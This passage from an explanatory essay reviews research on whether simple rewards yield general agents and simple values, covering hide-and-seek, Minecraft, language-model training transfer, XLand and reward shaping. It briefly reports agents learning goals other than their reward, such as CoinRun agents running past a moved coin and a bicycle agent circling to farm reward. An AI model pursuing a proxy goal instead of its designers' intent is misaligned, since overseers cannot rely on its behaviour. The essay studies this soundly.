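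The teams went through six phases. At first the hiders ran and the seekers chased them. The hiders then learned to build shelters from boxes, and the seekers learned to climb in with ramps. The hiders responded by locking the ramps in place before the seekers could use them. Later the seekers learned to ride on a box and jump into a shelter, and the hiders began to lock all the boxes too. The reward never changed, but each team's success gave the other a harder problem.

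This took a huge amount of practice. VentureBeat's *OpenAI and DeepMind teach AI to work as a team* reports that a standard run needed 132.3 million games before the hiders learned to deal with the ramps. A child who played 20 games a day would need about 18,000 years to play that many.

Baker's team used five new tests to see whether the skills were general. One tested whether agents understood that objects still exist when out of sight, and others involved memory or building. All of them used the same kinds of objects and movements as hide-and-seek. The team compared agents trained on hide-and-seek with untrained agents and with agents trained on a curiosity reward. On several tests the hide-and-seek agents learned faster or finished with better scores, but the differences were "not drastic". The researchers concluded that much of what these agents had learned was tied to the original game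 and hard to reuse. A person who could build a shelter to hide in could probably build one from a plan with little further practice, so the agents' tool use was less general than it looked.

Minecraft is a much larger world, in which players gather materials and make tools. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023), by Danijar Hafner and colleagues, describes DreamerV3, an algorithm that learns to predict the results of its actions, then practises inside those predictions. A version of the paper appeared in *Nature* in 2025. DreamerV3 was the first algorithm to collect diamonds in Minecraft without learning from human players, and it handled more than 150 tasks in various domains with the same settings.

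The reward for collecting diamonds was less simple than the goal sounds. The agent earned a point the first time it obtained each of twelve items: a log, planks, a stick, a crafting table, a wooden pickaxe, cobblestone, a stone pickaxe, iron ore, a furnace, an iron ingot, an iron pickaxe and a diamond. It also gained or lost small amounts as its health changed. An agent rewarded only for the diamond would almost never find one by chance, so it would have almost nothing to learn from. Even with the additional rewards, DreamerV3 obtained diamonds only occasionally, according to *TransDreamerV3* (2025).

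As with AlphaZero, the same algorithm learned each of the 150 tasks from scratch, and no single agent could do them all. Hafner and colleagues list a single world model that works across domains as future research. Their later system, in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025), learned to get diamonds from recorded play alone. Experienced human players need about 20 minutes, or 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions, to find a diamond. But the researchers guided the agent with a fixed sequence of prompts for intermediate tasks, so the result doesn't show what a reward for diamonds alone can produce either.

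### Predicting the next word

Language models are far more general than any of these agents, and their first stage of training has a very short objective. The model reads part of a text and assigns a probability to every word or piece of a word that could come next. If it gave probability p to the one that actually came next, the penalty is −log₂ p. For example, the penalty is 1 bit for a probability of 1/2 and 3 bits for 1/8. Training adjusts the model to reduce the average penalty.

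Keeping the penalty low requires very different abilities in different kinds of text. Completing "The capital of Mongolia is" requires a fact. Predicting the last line of a computer program may require working out what the earlier lines do, and understanding why one character is avoiding another helps in predicting a novel. This seems similar to the squirrel argument, with text as the environment instead of a forest.

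Silver and colleagues nonetheless doubted that prediction could be enough by itself, because it provides no principle for choosing actions. They also expected learning from a fixed dataset to work only for problems already largely solved in that data. They were partly right about actions. During this stage, a model's predictions don't affect what text comes next, so it has nothing to achieve beyond prediction. But developers can turn a predictor into something that acts, for instance by having it continue a text in which an assistant carries out a task. Most of its ability then comes from the prediction training, although the training objective made no reference to assistants or tasks.

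This generality comes partly from the training text, which was written by people with countless different aims. A model trained with the same objective on only records of chess games would learn to predict chess moves. AlphaZero's reward and the language model's objective are both short, so the difference in breadth between the two systems must come mostly from what they trained on.

### Training on mathematics alone

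After this stage, developers usually train language models further with reinforcement learning, which allows a more direct test. The model writes several solutions to a problem, and a checker rewards those with the right final answer. Researchers can limit the problems to one subject and measure how the model's other abilities change.

In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) tested more than 20 public models that were good at mathematics and found that most had not improved in other areas. They then trained two copies of Qwen3-14B-Base on the same mathematics problems. They trained one with reinforcement learning, rewarding only correct answers, and the other with supervised fine-tuning, in which it imitated worked solutions from a larger model.

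| Test | Before training | After reinforcement learning | After imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (MATH500) | 60.4 | 87.8 | 85.0 |
| Coding (LiveCodeBench) | 29.7 | 40.6 | 21.9 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 69.2 | 70.0 | 42.3 |
| Questions in a conversation (CoQA) | 10.0 | 28.2 | 1.7 |

Both copies became much better at mathematics, but only the one with the simple reward also improved on the other three tests. Some of the changes in score may reflect the form of the answers. A model that scores 1.7 percent on questions about a short passage can probably still understand the passage, but may be writing long solutions where the test expects a few words.

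In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a smaller language model on mathematics, chemistry questions or the use of software tools, and a robot model on picking up a can. Models trained with reinforcement learning improved at the new skill while their performance on unrelated tests hardly changed, whereas models trained by imitation got worse at old skills as they learned the new one.

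This happens because reinforcement learning works with answers the model already gives. Suppose a network sees a handwritten 4 and must name any even digit. It first gives 60 percent probability to "4", 20 percent to "8" and 20 percent to odd digits. Rewarding any even answer reinforces both "4" and "8", so the network can end up near 75 and 25 percent, the smallest change that removes all the errors. A teacher who labels every even digit "0" would force the network to abandon both good answers. In a small experiment of this kind, the distance between the network's old and new probabilities accounted for 96 percent of the variation in forgetting, compared with 71 percent in language models. When Shenfeld and colleagues chose labels that kept this distance as small as possible, imitation caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning did.

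Later work broadly supports the earlier findings but suggests that distance doesn't fully explain forgetting. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) found that reinforcement learning preserved more of a model's internal circuits, although the model learned the new task more slowly. In *Simple Recipe Works* (2026), robot models learned a series of tasks with little forgetting, but they forgot more when the researchers replaced reinforcement learning with imitation.

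This evidence shows that a narrow reward needn't destroy general ability. It is much weaker evidence that a narrow reward can create general ability, because the models had already been trained on a vast amount of text. To judge whether it can, we need to look at which abilities improve. In *When Domains Interact*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained copies of Qwen3-4B-Base on one of four subjects and tested each copy on all four. The table gives the gains in percentage points.

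| Trained on | Mathematics | Science | Logic | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 25.7 | 9.0 | 9.0 | 3.8 |
| Science | 20.8 | 27.3 | 3.6 | 2.3 |
| Logic | 24.2 | 13.4 | 76.6 | 3.4 |
| Puzzles | 18.2 | 18.5 | 12.8 | 26.7 |

Training on any of the four subjects raised mathematics scores by about 20 points, while almost nothing except practice with puzzles improved puzzle scores. Yang and colleagues suspect that the model's original training text contained a lot of mathematics but few such puzzles. If so, training on logic mostly made existing mathematical ability easier to use. Training could also lower scores. When they trained a model on science and then on mathematics, its science score fell from 38.3 to 25.4 percent, whereas the opposite order raised it to 40.8 percent.

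Some of the gains on the science test probably came from the models giving usable answers more often. The test offers four options per question, so blind guessing should score 25 percent. The models began at 8 to 11 percent, and the copy trained on mathematics rose only to 19.6 percent, so they must often have failed to give a usable answer.

A comparison with *Where and What to Reward?* (Yin, Fu and colleagues, 2026) supports this suspicion. The researchers started from the same model, but it scored 43.4 percent on a version of the same science test before any further training, and training on mathematics did not change that score. They also compared the simple reward for correct answers with a far more complicated one, produced by a second neural network with 8 billion parameters that had learned from human preferences how to score responses.

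| Test | Before training | Mathematics, rewarded for correct answers | Conversation, scored by the second network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (MATH500) | 71.6 | 79.8 | 79.2 |
| Coding (HumanEval) | 58.5 | 82.9 | 82.3 |
| Science (GPQA-Diamond) | 43.4 | 43.4 | 49.0 |
| Open-ended requests (AlpacaEval 2) | 4.3 | 29.9 | 61.2 |

The simple reward did as well as the complicated one in mathematics and coding, even though the mathematics problems included almost no programming. Yin and colleagues checked the mathematics errors and found that most of the improvement came from better reasoning and only a small part from the form of the answers. On open-ended requests, the simple reward produced less than half the score of the complicated one. When the researchers used the complicated reward with mathematics problems, the score on open-ended requests still reached only 34.3. The model seems to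 have needed both varied requests and a reward that distinguished good responses from bad ones.

*Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (October 2026) rewarded models for finding counterexamples to mathematical statements. The score on MATH-500 rose from 13 percent to 55 percent after an initial stage of imitation, and to 65 percent after reinforcement learning, although neither stage used problems from that test. This is again transfer from one kind of mathematics to another. The models in all of these experiments are also fairly small, with about 3 to 14 billion parameters where the researchers give a size, so larger ones may transfer more.

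### From simple rewards to simple values

Even if one simple reward did produce a generally intelligent agent, that agent might not have simple values. Its learned goals could differ from its reward, as with the coin-guessing agent, and more demanding training creates even more ways for this to happen.

Selection for reproductive fitness alone gave animals many separate drives. Vamplew and colleagues point out that these drives differ in urgency, because an animal should respond to pain immediately but can put off eating for hours. Training a learning program on one reward might likewise give it several final goals if it faced similar problems. Silver and colleagues allow for something like this when they mention that an agent's internal reward may differ from the designer's goal.

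In 2022, Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained agents in a simple video game to reach a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agents often ran straight past it to the end. An observer who knew only the reward would have said that the agents wanted coins, but in this case they had learned a different goal that was about as simple as the reward.

An agent can also end up with fewer values than its reward has terms. DreamerV3 was rewarded for twelve milestones, but this doesn't imply that the trained agent values planks and furnaces for their own sake, since an agent that cared only about diamonds would collect them too. Researchers could test this by giving it an iron pickaxe at the start and seeing whether it still makes a wooden one. It might do so out of habit, so they would need to vary the situation in several ways.

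Language models are harder to interpret. Next-word prediction rewards a model equally for continuing a sermon, a threat or a shopping list, and it is unclear whether the resulting model has any final goals. Later reinforcement learning on mathematics doesn't obviously give it a single goal. An agent that cared only about answering mathematics problems correctly would have no reason of its own to follow a request for a three-paragraph reply, yet Huan and colleagues' model followed instructions as well after this training as before. It may have kept a variety of goals from its earlier training, or just a variety of habits.

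## Does training on many goals make an agent more general?

Training can vary in its goals or its surroundings. In reinforcement learning, a new goal means a new reward function, while new surroundings can mean a different layout, objects, physical rules or opponents. A household robot that practises a thousand chores in one kitchen is training on many goals, while one that practises making tea in a thousand kitchens has varied surroundings but only one goal.

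The distinction matters because an agent with simple values can live in varied surroundings but can't, by definition, have many final goals. If practice in varied surroundings is enough to make an agent general, having one goal is no obstacle. But if an agent needs practice with many goals, training it on a single reward may not make it fully general, however varied its surroundings are. Most experiments vary goals and surroundings together, so they can't distinguish these possibilities.

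The best-known experiments date from 2019 to 2023. Their agents are far less capable than current AI systems, but this section is about how the results changed as the training became more varied.

### One goal, many levels

*Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) introduced Procgen, a set of 16 simple video games. A program randomly generates each game's levels, varying the layout, the appearance of objects, and where and when enemies arrive. *Lifelong Reinforcement Learning with Modulating Masks* (2022) notes that the reward function differs from game to game. Cobbe and colleagues trained a separate agent for each game, so each agent had one fixed goal and varied surroundings.

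Researchers trained agents on sets of 100 to 100,000 levels, then tested them on levels they had never seen. Each agent trained for 200 million steps, so an agent with 100 levels averaged 2 million steps on each, while an agent with 10,000 levels averaged 20,000.

In almost every game, agents trained on few levels did much better on those levels than on new ones. Closing the gap took as many as 10,000 training levels. In many games, once the training set passed a certain size, adding levels even improved scores on the training levels. Cobbe and colleagues suggest that a large training set acts as a kind of curriculum, where learning on some levels helps an agent with others.

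They also gave agents the same levels in the same order every time. An agent started at the first level, moved on when it succeeded and returned to the start when it failed. In most games the agents became competent at the first several levels. But when the researchers mixed in other levels, they found that the agents had learned almost nothing about the game in general.

This is close to the test proposed earlier, which keeps an agent's goal fixed and changes its surroundings. It shows that an agent with a single goal can learn to cope with unfamiliar surroundings if its training is varied enough. However, this generality is modest, because the new levels came from the same generator as the old ones and the games mostly require an agent to recognise objects and react quickly. An agent that had mastered 100,000 levels of one game would still have had no practice at the other 15.

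Variety also seems to help only with what varies. Langosco and colleagues trained their agents on a version of CoinRun, one of the 16 games, in which the coin's position never varied. The agents could handle new layouts, but they ran straight past the coin when it was moved.

### Many goals in many worlds

DeepMind varied goals as well. Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues (2021), in *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents*, described XLand, a simulated 3D space in which a program creates tasks by combining three things:

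- a world, meaning the terrain and the starting positions of the objects and players
- a game, meaning a goal for each player
- the other players, if there are any, which are usually agents from earlier training

The program builds goals from short statements such as "I am holding the purple sphere" or "the opponent can see me", which it can negate and join with "and" or "or". One goal might be to hold a purple sphere while standing near a yellow one, or to keep an opponent in sight. The agent earns a point for every time step in which its goal is true. It receives a description of its own goal but not of the other players' goals.

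About 200 possible statements can be combined into more than 10^18 goals of moderate length, and a world of nine by nine tiles can have more than 10^16 layouts. The agents trained on only a tiny part of this space, about 700,000 games in 4,000 worlds. Each agent still learned to play many games, unlike AlphaZero.

To test the agents, Stooke and colleagues set aside 1,678 combinations of a world and a game and paired each with seven co-players, which made 11,746 tasks. They also wrote 42 tasks by hand, including versions of hide-and-seek and capture the flag. The final agent earned some reward in 95 percent of the generated tasks, including every one that a human could have completed. That is a low bar, since reaching the goal for one of the 900 time steps would count. The result on the handwritten tasks is more impressive, because the agent's goal was true for an average of 585 of the 900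 steps.

In one hand-designed task, the agent had to reach a pyramid on an upper floor with no ramp, a situation that could not have occurred in training. It threw objects around until a slab happened to land against the upper floor, froze the slab in place with a gadget, and walked up it. The agent may not have planned this, since Stooke and colleagues mention that it could just have a habit of throwing things around when nothing else works. But a habit of experimenting is useful in many tasks, and an agent that practised only one task might never need it.

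The researchers normally filtered the tasks during training. An agent practised a task only if it was not already doing very well, could reliably do better than random movement, and could not get a good score by moving at random. When the researchers removed this filter, performance fell by about 65 percent. Without the filter, agents could still get tasks from the whole range, including many that were too hard or too easy to teach them anything, so the drop does not show what happens when tasks become less varied. In another comparison, agents that started from scratch with neither the filter nor a special reward for exploring learned nothing useful. If anything, these results suggest that a beginner can fail because its tasks are too varied.

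### A larger pool of tasks

DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team made a more direct comparison in *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023). The team extended XLand with rules about what happens when objects meet. For example, a rule might replace a yellow sphere and a black cube with a purple cube when the two come close together. Some rules are hidden, so the agent has to discover them by experiment. The extended space contains more than 10^40 possible tasks.

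The agent, called AdA, gets several attempts at each task, each lasting 10 to 40 seconds. The task restarts after each attempt, but AdA keeps its memory of earlier ones. This lets it learn a new task without further training of its network, much as a person can get better at an unfamiliar puzzle within a few minutes.

The team tested AdA on 1,000 generated tasks outside its training set and on 30 handwritten single-player tasks. With more attempts, AdA improved on over 80 percent of the generated tasks. On the handwritten ones, it improved about as quickly as human players did. Humans could do a few tasks that AdA could not, including one that requires using one object as a tool to move another. Such situations are extremely rare in XLand, so even AdA's failures seem to come from gaps in its training.

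The team then trained agents on two pools of tasks.

| | Smaller pool | Larger pool | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worlds | 4,000 | 50,000 | 12.5 times |
| Games | 50,000 | 500,000 | 10 times |
| Possible tasks | 200 million | 25 billion | 125 times |

Agents trained on the larger pool of tasks scored higher on unseen tasks than agents of the same size trained on the smaller pool. The improvement was greatest on the tasks agents found hardest, and larger networks benefited more than smaller ones. This is good evidence that more varied training makes agents more general. But the number of worlds and the number of games rose together, so we can't tell from this comparison which helped.

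Increasing only the number of games wouldn't have solved the problem, because a game in the extended version of XLand specifies both the goal and the rules for what happens when objects meet, and those rules are part of the agent's surroundings. For example, two agents with the same goal of holding a purple cube face very different problems if one can pick up a cube and the other has to find out how to make one.

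*Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* also compares training on two equally large sets of tasks, one simpler than the other. Larger networks helped less when the tasks were simpler. That fits the idea that agents need challenging surroundings, but the team tested each group of agents on tasks like those it had trained on, rather than giving both groups the same test.

### From memorising to learning

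A simpler experiment shows more clearly what changes inside an agent as it trains on more tasks. In *General-Purpose In-Context Learning by Meta-Learning Transformers*, Kirsch, Harrison and colleagues (2022) trained networks to classify images. Like AdA, the networks had to work out a new task from a series of examples, though this was not reinforcement learning.

The researchers turned a standard collection of handwritten digits into thousands of tasks. For each task, they scrambled the images with a random formula and shuffled the labels, so a 3 might look like noise and have the label "7". The network saw a series of labelled images from one task and had to label the next image.

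Its behaviour went through three phases as the number of training tasks increased. With few tasks, it memorised them all, so it labelled their images well from the start and more examples didn't help. With more tasks, it used the first examples to recognise which familiar task it had been given, but it failed on unfamiliar ones. With enough tasks, it learned a general way to learn from examples, and it improved within a series even on new tasks.

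The last phase needed at least 8,192 tasks and a sufficiently large network that could look back over the earlier examples. An ordinary network that received only one image at a time could memorise more tasks if it was larger, but it never learned to handle new ones.

A network trained only on scrambled digits could then learn to classify pictures of clothing. After 99 examples, it labelled the hundredth correctly 62 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent for guessing. It reached only 19 percent on small colour photographs of animals and vehicles, so its learning method was general but not very powerful.

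The number 8,192 is unlikely to apply to other agents. Its similarity to the 10,000 levels in Procgen is probably a coincidence, because a scrambled set of digits and a video game level are very different units. More generally, variety may do little until it passes some threshold, so a researcher who compared agents with 10 and 100 goals might find no difference even if 10,000 goals would have a large effect.

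It is also unclear whether Kirsch and colleagues varied the network's goals. Scrambling the images changes the network's inputs, and shuffling the labels changes which answers are correct, but the network is always trained to predict the next label. We could describe this as training on thousands of goals or on one goal in thousands of environments.

Training an agent on many goals does not necessarily give it many final goals. The agents in XLand received a description of their current goal, and training reinforced behavior that made the description true. Such an agent might come to value many things, or it might have the single final goal of doing what the description says. In the second case, it would have simple values despite its varied instructions, like Legg and Hutter's dog, which learns many tricks but only wants treats.

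### Do agents trained on more goals pursue more things?

Google DeepMind has continued to develop agents that can act in many worlds, and *SIMA 2* (Bolton, Lerchner and colleagues, 2025) presents one for virtual worlds. This agent is less useful for separating the effects of goals from those of surroundings, because it is built on Gemini, a Google model already trained on a vast amount of other data. We therefore can't attribute its general ability to the variety of its virtual worlds alone.

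Current work on language models has a similar problem. When Yang and colleagues trained models on mathematics, science, logic or puzzles, each change of subject changed both the material and what counted as a good answer. The same happens when developers train a language model in more environments. Booking flights on a website and repairing faulty code involve different surroundings as well as different goals.

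*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) comes closer to varying goals alone, although it measures what agents pursue instead of how capable they are. Brown and Young trained agents to reach an object in a small maze. There were 12 possible goals, since the object could be a cross, diamond, plus sign or ring, in black, red or blue. An agent earned 1 point for reaching its object and lost 0.1 for every other step. The maze was new each time, but the same generator produced every maze.

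Twelve agents each trained on one goal for 3 million steps. Copies of these agents then trained for another 3 million steps with one of eight red or black objects as the goal. This produced another 96 agents, including some that trained on the same object in both stages.

Next, Brown and Young put each agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which one it reached first, if either. They used 24 objects, including some with a colour or shape that had never been a training goal, and tested all 276 possible pairs 100 times each. They summarised the results with Elo scores, which chess organisations use to rank players. Here the objects are the players, and an object wins when the agent chooses it. If one object's score is d points higher than another's, the agent should choose it with probability:

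1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

If one object scores 100 points higher than another, the agent should choose it 64 percent of the time. With a lead of 400 points, that rises to 91 percent. Reaching neither object counts as another option with a score of zero, so the agent would usually ignore an object with a negative score.

To check whether each agent's choices were consistent enough for the scores to be meaningful, the researchers calculated scores from three quarters of the pairs and used them to predict the rest. Excluding near ties, the scores correctly predicted which object an agent would reach more often in about 90 percent of cases. The agents therefore had fairly consistent preferences, even though their training had never required them to choose between most of these objects.

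On average the agents ignored most objects, but those whose goals had included a wider range of colours and shapes pursued more objects. Preferences from the first stage of training also tended to persist through the second. For example, an agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a cross still favoured blue objects and diamonds.

But a second goal did not always add a strong new preference. If both goals were red, the agent came to value red more and learned to value the second object's shape less than it otherwise would have. Brown and Young explain this with a model in which the values of the goal's features change until the whole object is worth a fixed amount. Suppose, for simplicity, that this amount is 1, all features start at 0, and training changes colour and shape equally. An agent trained on a red diamond ends up valuing red and diamonds at 0.5 each. If its next goal is a red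 cross, that object is already worth 0.5 because it is red, so training adds only 0.25 to red and 0.25 to crosses.

| Training goals | Different features | Final values | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red diamond | 2 | Red 0.5, diamond 0.5 | 1 |
| Red diamond, then red diamond again | 2 | Red 0.5, diamond 0.5 | 1 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 3 | Red 0.75, diamond 0.5, cross 0.25 | 1.5 |
| Red diamond, then black cross | 4 | Red, diamond, black and cross 0.5 each | 2 |

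In this version, the total value rises with the number of different features, while more training on the same object adds nothing. The full model also allows for features that agents learn more readily than others (crosses had the strongest effect and black the weakest) and for training on one feature to affect the value of another. Its average prediction error was 0.151, compared with 0.153 for a version that left out the order of the goals, 0.204 for a version based only on the last goal, and 0.368 for random guesses. So the agents' earlier goals mattered, but the order of the goals usually made little difference.

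The finding about variety is less secure than the finding that early preferences persist. Every agent with three or four features trained in two stages, while 12 of the 20 agents with two features trained in only one. Longer training may therefore explain part of the difference. Comparing the 40 agents with three features to the 48 with four would avoid this problem, because all of them trained for 6 million steps. Brown and Young also trained each agent only once, so chance could have affected individual results, although it is less likely to explain patterns across many agents.

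Even if the finding is right, an agent can pursue more objects without having more complex values. An agent that runs to any object it sees pursues more things than one that wants only red crosses, but "reach an object" is a shorter description than "reach a red cross". Training on more goals could therefore make an agent's values both broader and simpler to describe.

The finding also doesn't show that these agents were more intelligent. Brown and Young did not test whether agents with two goals navigated unfamiliar mazes better or learned new things faster. An agent can ignore a blue ring because it doesn't want it, and an agent that goes to the ring doesn't need any extra skill to do so.

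### The missing experiment

None of these experiments isolates the effect of goal variety on general ability. Procgen varied the worlds but kept the goal fixed. The experiment with AdA varied both. Brown and Young mostly varied goals, but measured preferences rather than general ability. Isolating the effect would require training agents on every combination of few or many goals and few or many worlds, with the same network and amount of computation for each. XLand would be suitable if the co-players and the rules about objects stayed the same when the goals changed.

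The simplest version has four groups of agents. The table shows how well each group should do on unfamiliar tasks if general ability depends on varied surroundings, on varied goals, or on the combination.

| Training | Surroundings matter | Goals matter | Agents need both |
|---|---|---|---|
| One goal, one world | Poorly | Poorly | Poorly |
| One goal, 10,000 worlds | Well | Poorly | Poorly |
| 10,000 goals, one world | Poorly | Well | Poorly |
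| 10,000 goals, 10,000 worlds | Well | Well | Well |

Researchers would also need groups between these extremes, because the effect of variety might appear only above a threshold, as it did for Kirsch and colleagues. They would have to repeat the single-goal conditions with many different goals. An agent may learn little from "stand near the sphere" in any world, but it could learn a lot from "keep the sphere away from the opponent". If researchers tested only an easy goal, they might conclude that agents need many goals when one demanding goal would be enough.

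Giving every agent the same amount of computation is fair, but the agents trained with the most variety might do badly simply because they needed more training. Ten thousand goals in 10,000 worlds make 100 million combinations. If each agent trains for 10 billion steps and each attempt lasts 300 steps, it gets about 33 million attempts, so it would never see most of the combinations. Testing the agents at several points during training would show whether the group with the most variety was still catching up.

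The choice of test matters most, because an agent that has always pursued one goal, like the sand-counting agent, could score close to zero on new goals even if it had all the necessary skills. Two tests would be fairer. In the first, each agent would pursue a familiar goal in a new kind of world. In the second, each would get the same short period of training on a new goal, and researchers would measure how quickly it improved. Stooke and colleagues did something like the second test when they gave their XLand agent about 30 minutes of extra training on new tasks. It often improved dramatically, while agents trained from scratch often failed completely. Repeating that test with an agent trained on only one goal, but in thousands of worlds, would show how much of the advantage came from practising many goals.

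## Do weaker learners need more complicated rewards?

Researchers usually train an agent on many goals to make it more general, but an agent may also need extra rewards because it is too limited to manage with one. A child who can't imagine playing in an orchestra ten years from now may still practise the violin if she likes the sound or wants a sticker. An adult who can plan that far ahead may practise without either. If extra rewards mostly make up for an agent's weaknesses, stronger agents should need fewer of them. Simple rewards would then suit intelligent agents better than unintelligent ones, the opposite of what the bacterium and the dog suggest.

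### The optimal reward problem

Engineers normally reward an agent for whatever they want it to achieve. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, asked whether this is the best choice. Their simulated agents had a fitness, which stands for reproductive success, and a separate reward, from which they learned. For a given learner and a given range of environments, the optimal reward function is the one that leads to the highest average fitness:

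r* = the r that maximises E[F(h)]

Here h is the history of one lifetime, in which the agent learns from reward function r in an environment picked at random from the range. F(h) is the agent's fitness in that lifetime, and E is the average over all such lifetimes. The best reward function depends on the learner as well as on the environments, so a reward that helps an agent with a poor memory may be pointless for one with a good memory.

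Singh, Lewis and colleagues point out in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* that the optimal reward can never do worse than rewarding fitness directly, because the direct reward is one of the candidates. Experiments must therefore test whether some other reward does better, and why.

In one experiment, an agent lived in a six-by-six grid with food in one corner and water in another. Each meal added one to its fitness. Drinking added nothing, but the agent couldn't eat while thirsty, and it became thirsty again about ten steps after a drink. The corners changed from one lifetime to the next, so every agent had to learn where to go.

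Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 reward functions. Every one that beat the best fitness-based reward penalised thirst, even though thirst had no direct effect on fitness. The best one subtracted 0.01 for each step on which the agent was hungry, and 0.05 if it was also thirsty. When the penalty for thirst was too large, agents spent so much time drinking that they ate too little.

In another experiment, food was inside two closed boxes, and the agent had to open a box and eat on the very next step or the food escaped. In one version, the boxes were empty for the first half of the agent's life. The best reward function made opening a box slightly rewarding in itself, so the agent learned to find and open boxes while they were still empty and could eat as soon as food appeared. An agent rewarded only for eating had to start learning at that point.

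Both extra rewards saved learning time. Singh and colleagues say that an agent that lived long enough in an unchanging world, and had a suitable learning method, could learn the best behaviour from a simple reward for eating.

### How far ahead an agent looks

Limited foresight can also make an extra reward useful. Suppose an agent starts in a corridor, with food five steps to the right and a dead end five steps to the left. It can look a fixed number of steps ahead, and it walks to the food if that is within range. Otherwise it has no reason to prefer either direction, so it steps left or right at random.

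A novelty bonus gives the agent a small reward for entering squares it hasn't visited recently. With this bonus added, an agent that can't see the food keeps walking into less familiar squares instead of wandering back and forth. Half the time it sets off to the right and reaches the food in 5 steps. The other half, it walks to the dead end first and reaches the food in 15 steps, so the average is 10.

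| Steps the agent looks ahead | Average steps to food, rewarded for food only | Average steps with a novelty bonus | Steps saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75 | 75 | 0 |
| 1 | 57 | 10 | 47 |
| 2 | 41 | 10 | 31 |
| 3 | 27 | 10 | 17 |
| 4 | 15 | 10 | 5 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |

An agent that looks five steps ahead sees the food at once, so it gains nothing from the bonus. An agent that doesn't look ahead at all gains nothing either, because it moves at random whatever the rewards are.

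Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, found the same pattern in a simulated bird that hunted worms in a three-by-three grid of dead-end corridors. The bird could see the worm, but reaching it sometimes required planning eight steps ahead. For each planning depth from 0 to 9, they searched for the best combination of a reward for eating and a bonus for actions the bird hadn't taken recently. The bonus made no difference at depths 0, 8 and 9. At depths 1 to 7 it helped greatly, and in some cases the bird did at least as well as one that planned two steps further without the bonus.

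These birds choose their actions by calculating which will bring the most reward, so the bonus is an additional final goal, not just a training aid. Apart from the very weakest, the weaker planners therefore did best with more complicated values than the strongest planners needed. Sorg and colleagues conjecture that an agent with no limits would never benefit from a reward that differs from its designer's goal.

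Real agents always have limits, though, and how much those limits matter depends on the task. A bird that plans eight steps ahead is effectively unlimited in a world of nine squares but would be very short-sighted in a forest. If more intelligent agents also take on harder problems, they may need extra rewards as much as simpler agents do.

### Weaknesses of perception and memory

Sorg and colleagues also tested a bird that planned as far ahead as it needed but could see a worm only when standing on it. After each meal, a new worm appeared at the end of one of the other two corridors. The bird didn't remember which ends it had already checked, and it expected to find food where it had found some before.

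| Bird | Worms eaten per 1,000 steps |
|---|---|
| Moves at random | 6.0 |
| Earns reward only for eating | 0.009 |
| Also earns a bonus for actions it hasn't taken recently | 74.5 |
| Remembers which corridors it has checked | 115.3 |

The bird with the simple reward usually got stuck waiting for food that never came, and did far worse than one that moved at random. The bonus kept it moving from corridor to corridor. But a better memory helped more than a better reward, since the bird that remembered where it had looked ate about 50% more worms than the bird with the bonus.

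In another world, the bird couldn't tell two squares inside a dark room apart. When it earned reward only for eating, it kept entering and leaving the room on the same side, expecting to come out on the other. The best reward penalised the bird for going where its predictions had been wrong and gave it a small bonus for actions it had rarely tried. This raised its catch from 13.8 to 89.5 worms per 1,000 steps, close to the 90.3 possible for a bird that always went around the room.

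The researchers then tested the bird in a world where a fan blew it away from the worm. With the reward tuned for the dark room, the bird ate 78.2 worms per 1,000 steps, almost as many as the 80.6 it ate with a reward tuned for the fan, and far more than the 33.5 it ate with a reward only for eating. This suggests that useful extra rewards can depend more on an agent's weaknesses than on its surroundings, although two very small worlds are not much evidence.

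The same reasoning may explain why animals want food and sex instead of descendants. Singh and colleagues quote the economists Larry Samuelson and Jeroen Swinkels, who argue that an agent that fully understood the world would do best if it cared only about its number of descendants. An animal without that understanding does better if it values eating and mating for their own sake. More intelligent animals need not have fewer innate drives, though. Humans understand reproduction far better than mice do, but they are far from understanding all the effects of their actions, and a baby has to eat long before it understands why.

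A more complicated reward also has to be designed, which moves part of the problem from the agent to whatever process designs the reward. Singh and colleagues tested 54,000 reward functions in the experiment with boxes, each over many lifetimes. Sorg, Lewis and Singh (2010), in *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent*, developed a method that needs less computation and improves the reward using what happens during the agent's life. Hamidi and Deacon (2025), in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, suggest that something like natural selection among patterns of brain activity might also adjust an animal's rewards within its lifetime, but they admit that such mechanisms are hypothetical.

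### Rewards that speed learning without changing the goal

Extra rewards can easily distract an agent. In 1998, Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm trained a program to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal and rewarded it for moving closer. Because they didn't penalize it for moving away, it learned to ride in circles near the start.

In 1999, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell published a way to avoid this problem, called potential-based shaping. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, which should be higher for more promising states. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives an additional reward:

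F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much a reward on the next step counts compared with the same reward now. If γ is 1 and the potential of each square in the corridor is minus its distance from the food, the agent gains 1 for each step towards the food and loses 1 for each step away. An agent that looks only one step ahead can now walk straight to the food. If it steps forward and back repeatedly, the gains and losses cancel out.

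The cancellation also works when γ is less than 1. Over two steps, from state 0 to state 1 to state 2, the discounted total of the additional rewards is:

(γΦ₁ − Φ₀) + γ(γΦ₂ − Φ₁) = γ²Φ₂ − Φ₀

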